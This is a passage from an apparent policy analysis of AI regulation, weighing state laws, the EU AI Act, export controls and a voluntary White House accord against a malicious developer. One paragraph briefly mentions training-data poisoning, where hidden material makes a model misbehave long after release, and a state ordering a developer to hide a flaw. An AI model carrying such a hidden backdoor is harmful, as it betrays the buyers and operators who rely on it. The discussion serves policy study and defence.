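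TechSpot mentions a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI and send developers who ignored the rules to prison for 20 years. A ban on building something can apply to developers whether they mean well or want to kill people. Prison might also deter executives more than a fine would.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. TechSpot describes it as "morally binding" and says it relies largely on companies to police themselves. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Those steps could catch honest mistakes and might embarrass a reckless company into changing its plans, but a malicious developer would have no reason to sign, except perhaps to look respectable.

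### Affiliation as a stand-in for intent

Governments that can't observe intent sometimes sort people by nationality, ownership or ties to a foreign state. US rules on dangerous pathogens, for example, exclude most nationals of countries on the list of terrorism sponsors. Export controls similarly restrict which countries and buyers may receive technology.

Controls can burden a developer that nobody suspects of malice, as the June controls on Anthropic did. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department acted because two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had very advanced hacking abilities. The danger lay in what the models could do and who might use them.

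A report on Chinese AI models distinguishes the developers themselves by affiliation. The Republican chairs of two House committees published it on November 20, 2026, after finding that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting downloadable Chinese models because the models were cheap and easy to customise. The chairs consider this adoption a security risk that would take years to reverse, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

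The best argument for such a rule is that a developer's intentions may not matter if its government can give it orders. The government could have the company hide a flaw in a model, and a buyer might not find it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe attacks of this kind, in which material hidden in the training data makes a model misbehave long after its release. Keeping untrusted models out of power stations is fairly cheap, because the operators can buy something else.

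Affiliation is a crude test for malice, though. Most Chinese developers presumably want customers, as American ones do, and the main suspect in the anthrax letters worked for the US Army. A ban on federal use also would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model. If an American company substantially modifies a Chinese model, both companies are its developers, so the model's nationality is hard to assign.

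New York and Illinois use affiliation more cautiously. Large developers must tell the state who owns them, and privately held ones must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more. Neither state bars a developer from building a model because of who owns the developer, but officials would know whom to investigate. A developer that files no statement in New York risks a fine of $1,000 a day, or only $365,000 a year.

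### Who would comply, and who could be stopped

The table applies three practical tests to a developer that is planning an attack.

| Instrument | Would it be large enough? | Would it comply? | Could the rule stop it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Only with a very large training run, and fines also require $500 million in revenue | Probably not, or only as a disguise | Perhaps, if an employee or auditor raised the alarm |
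| EU AI Act | More easily, but it must put the model on the market or into service | Probably not | Only if the Commission learned of the model |
| $1 billion spending rule | Only with exceptional wealth or state support | It would hide its spending | Depends on the duties attached |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not if it kept the system to itself | It would ignore the order | Rarely, because an order follows an incident |
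| Anthropic's draft | Only if it ran a leading lab | It would avoid the evaluators | A judge could block a release, but perhaps not secret use |
| White House accord | Only companies that sign are bound | It would not sign | No |
| Export controls | Size usually doesn't matter | It would look for a smuggler or a downloadable model | Yes, if it needed scarce chips it couldn't get elsewhere |

Whistleblower protection is the state laws' most promising way to catch a malicious developer, because it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. California and Illinois forbid developers above the computing threshold to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This could expose a malicious executive inside an otherwise normal company. It would be less useful against a group whose members all share the plan. The new protections also cover only employees whose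 job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, and a terrorist group probably wouldn't have any.

Illinois's auditors might also notice signs of harmful intent. The state would give them access to whatever they reasonably need, and they could not have a financial interest in the company. But their task is to check whether a large developer follows the law and its own safety framework, so they are more likely to find a skipped test than a secret weapons project.

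Supporters of these laws can fairly reply that they never intended the laws for terrorists. SB 53's stated purpose is transparency, and the law leaves every duty under other laws in place. Someone who builds a biological weapon in the United States, with or without AI, already faces life in prison. Attempt and conspiracy laws apply before an attack, and the federal hacking law covers people who deliberately use AI to break into computers. A duty to publish a safety framework would do little to deter someone willing to risk those sentences.

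This division of work makes sense for punishment but works less well for detection, because police can't use a weapons law against a plot they haven't heard about. The AI laws put companies in a good position to hear about one, especially when a criminal needs a legitimate developer's model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, and California and New York require the same.

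But under all three state laws, a developer must report a theft of its model weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If a group like Aum Shinrikyo stole a model that could help it make a virus, the developer could wait until somebody was hurt before telling the state. Requiring a report of every such theft would add very little work for honest developers and would give the police time to act. The state laws also place no duty on companies that rent out computing power, although these companies might be the first to see a large training run by an unknown customer.
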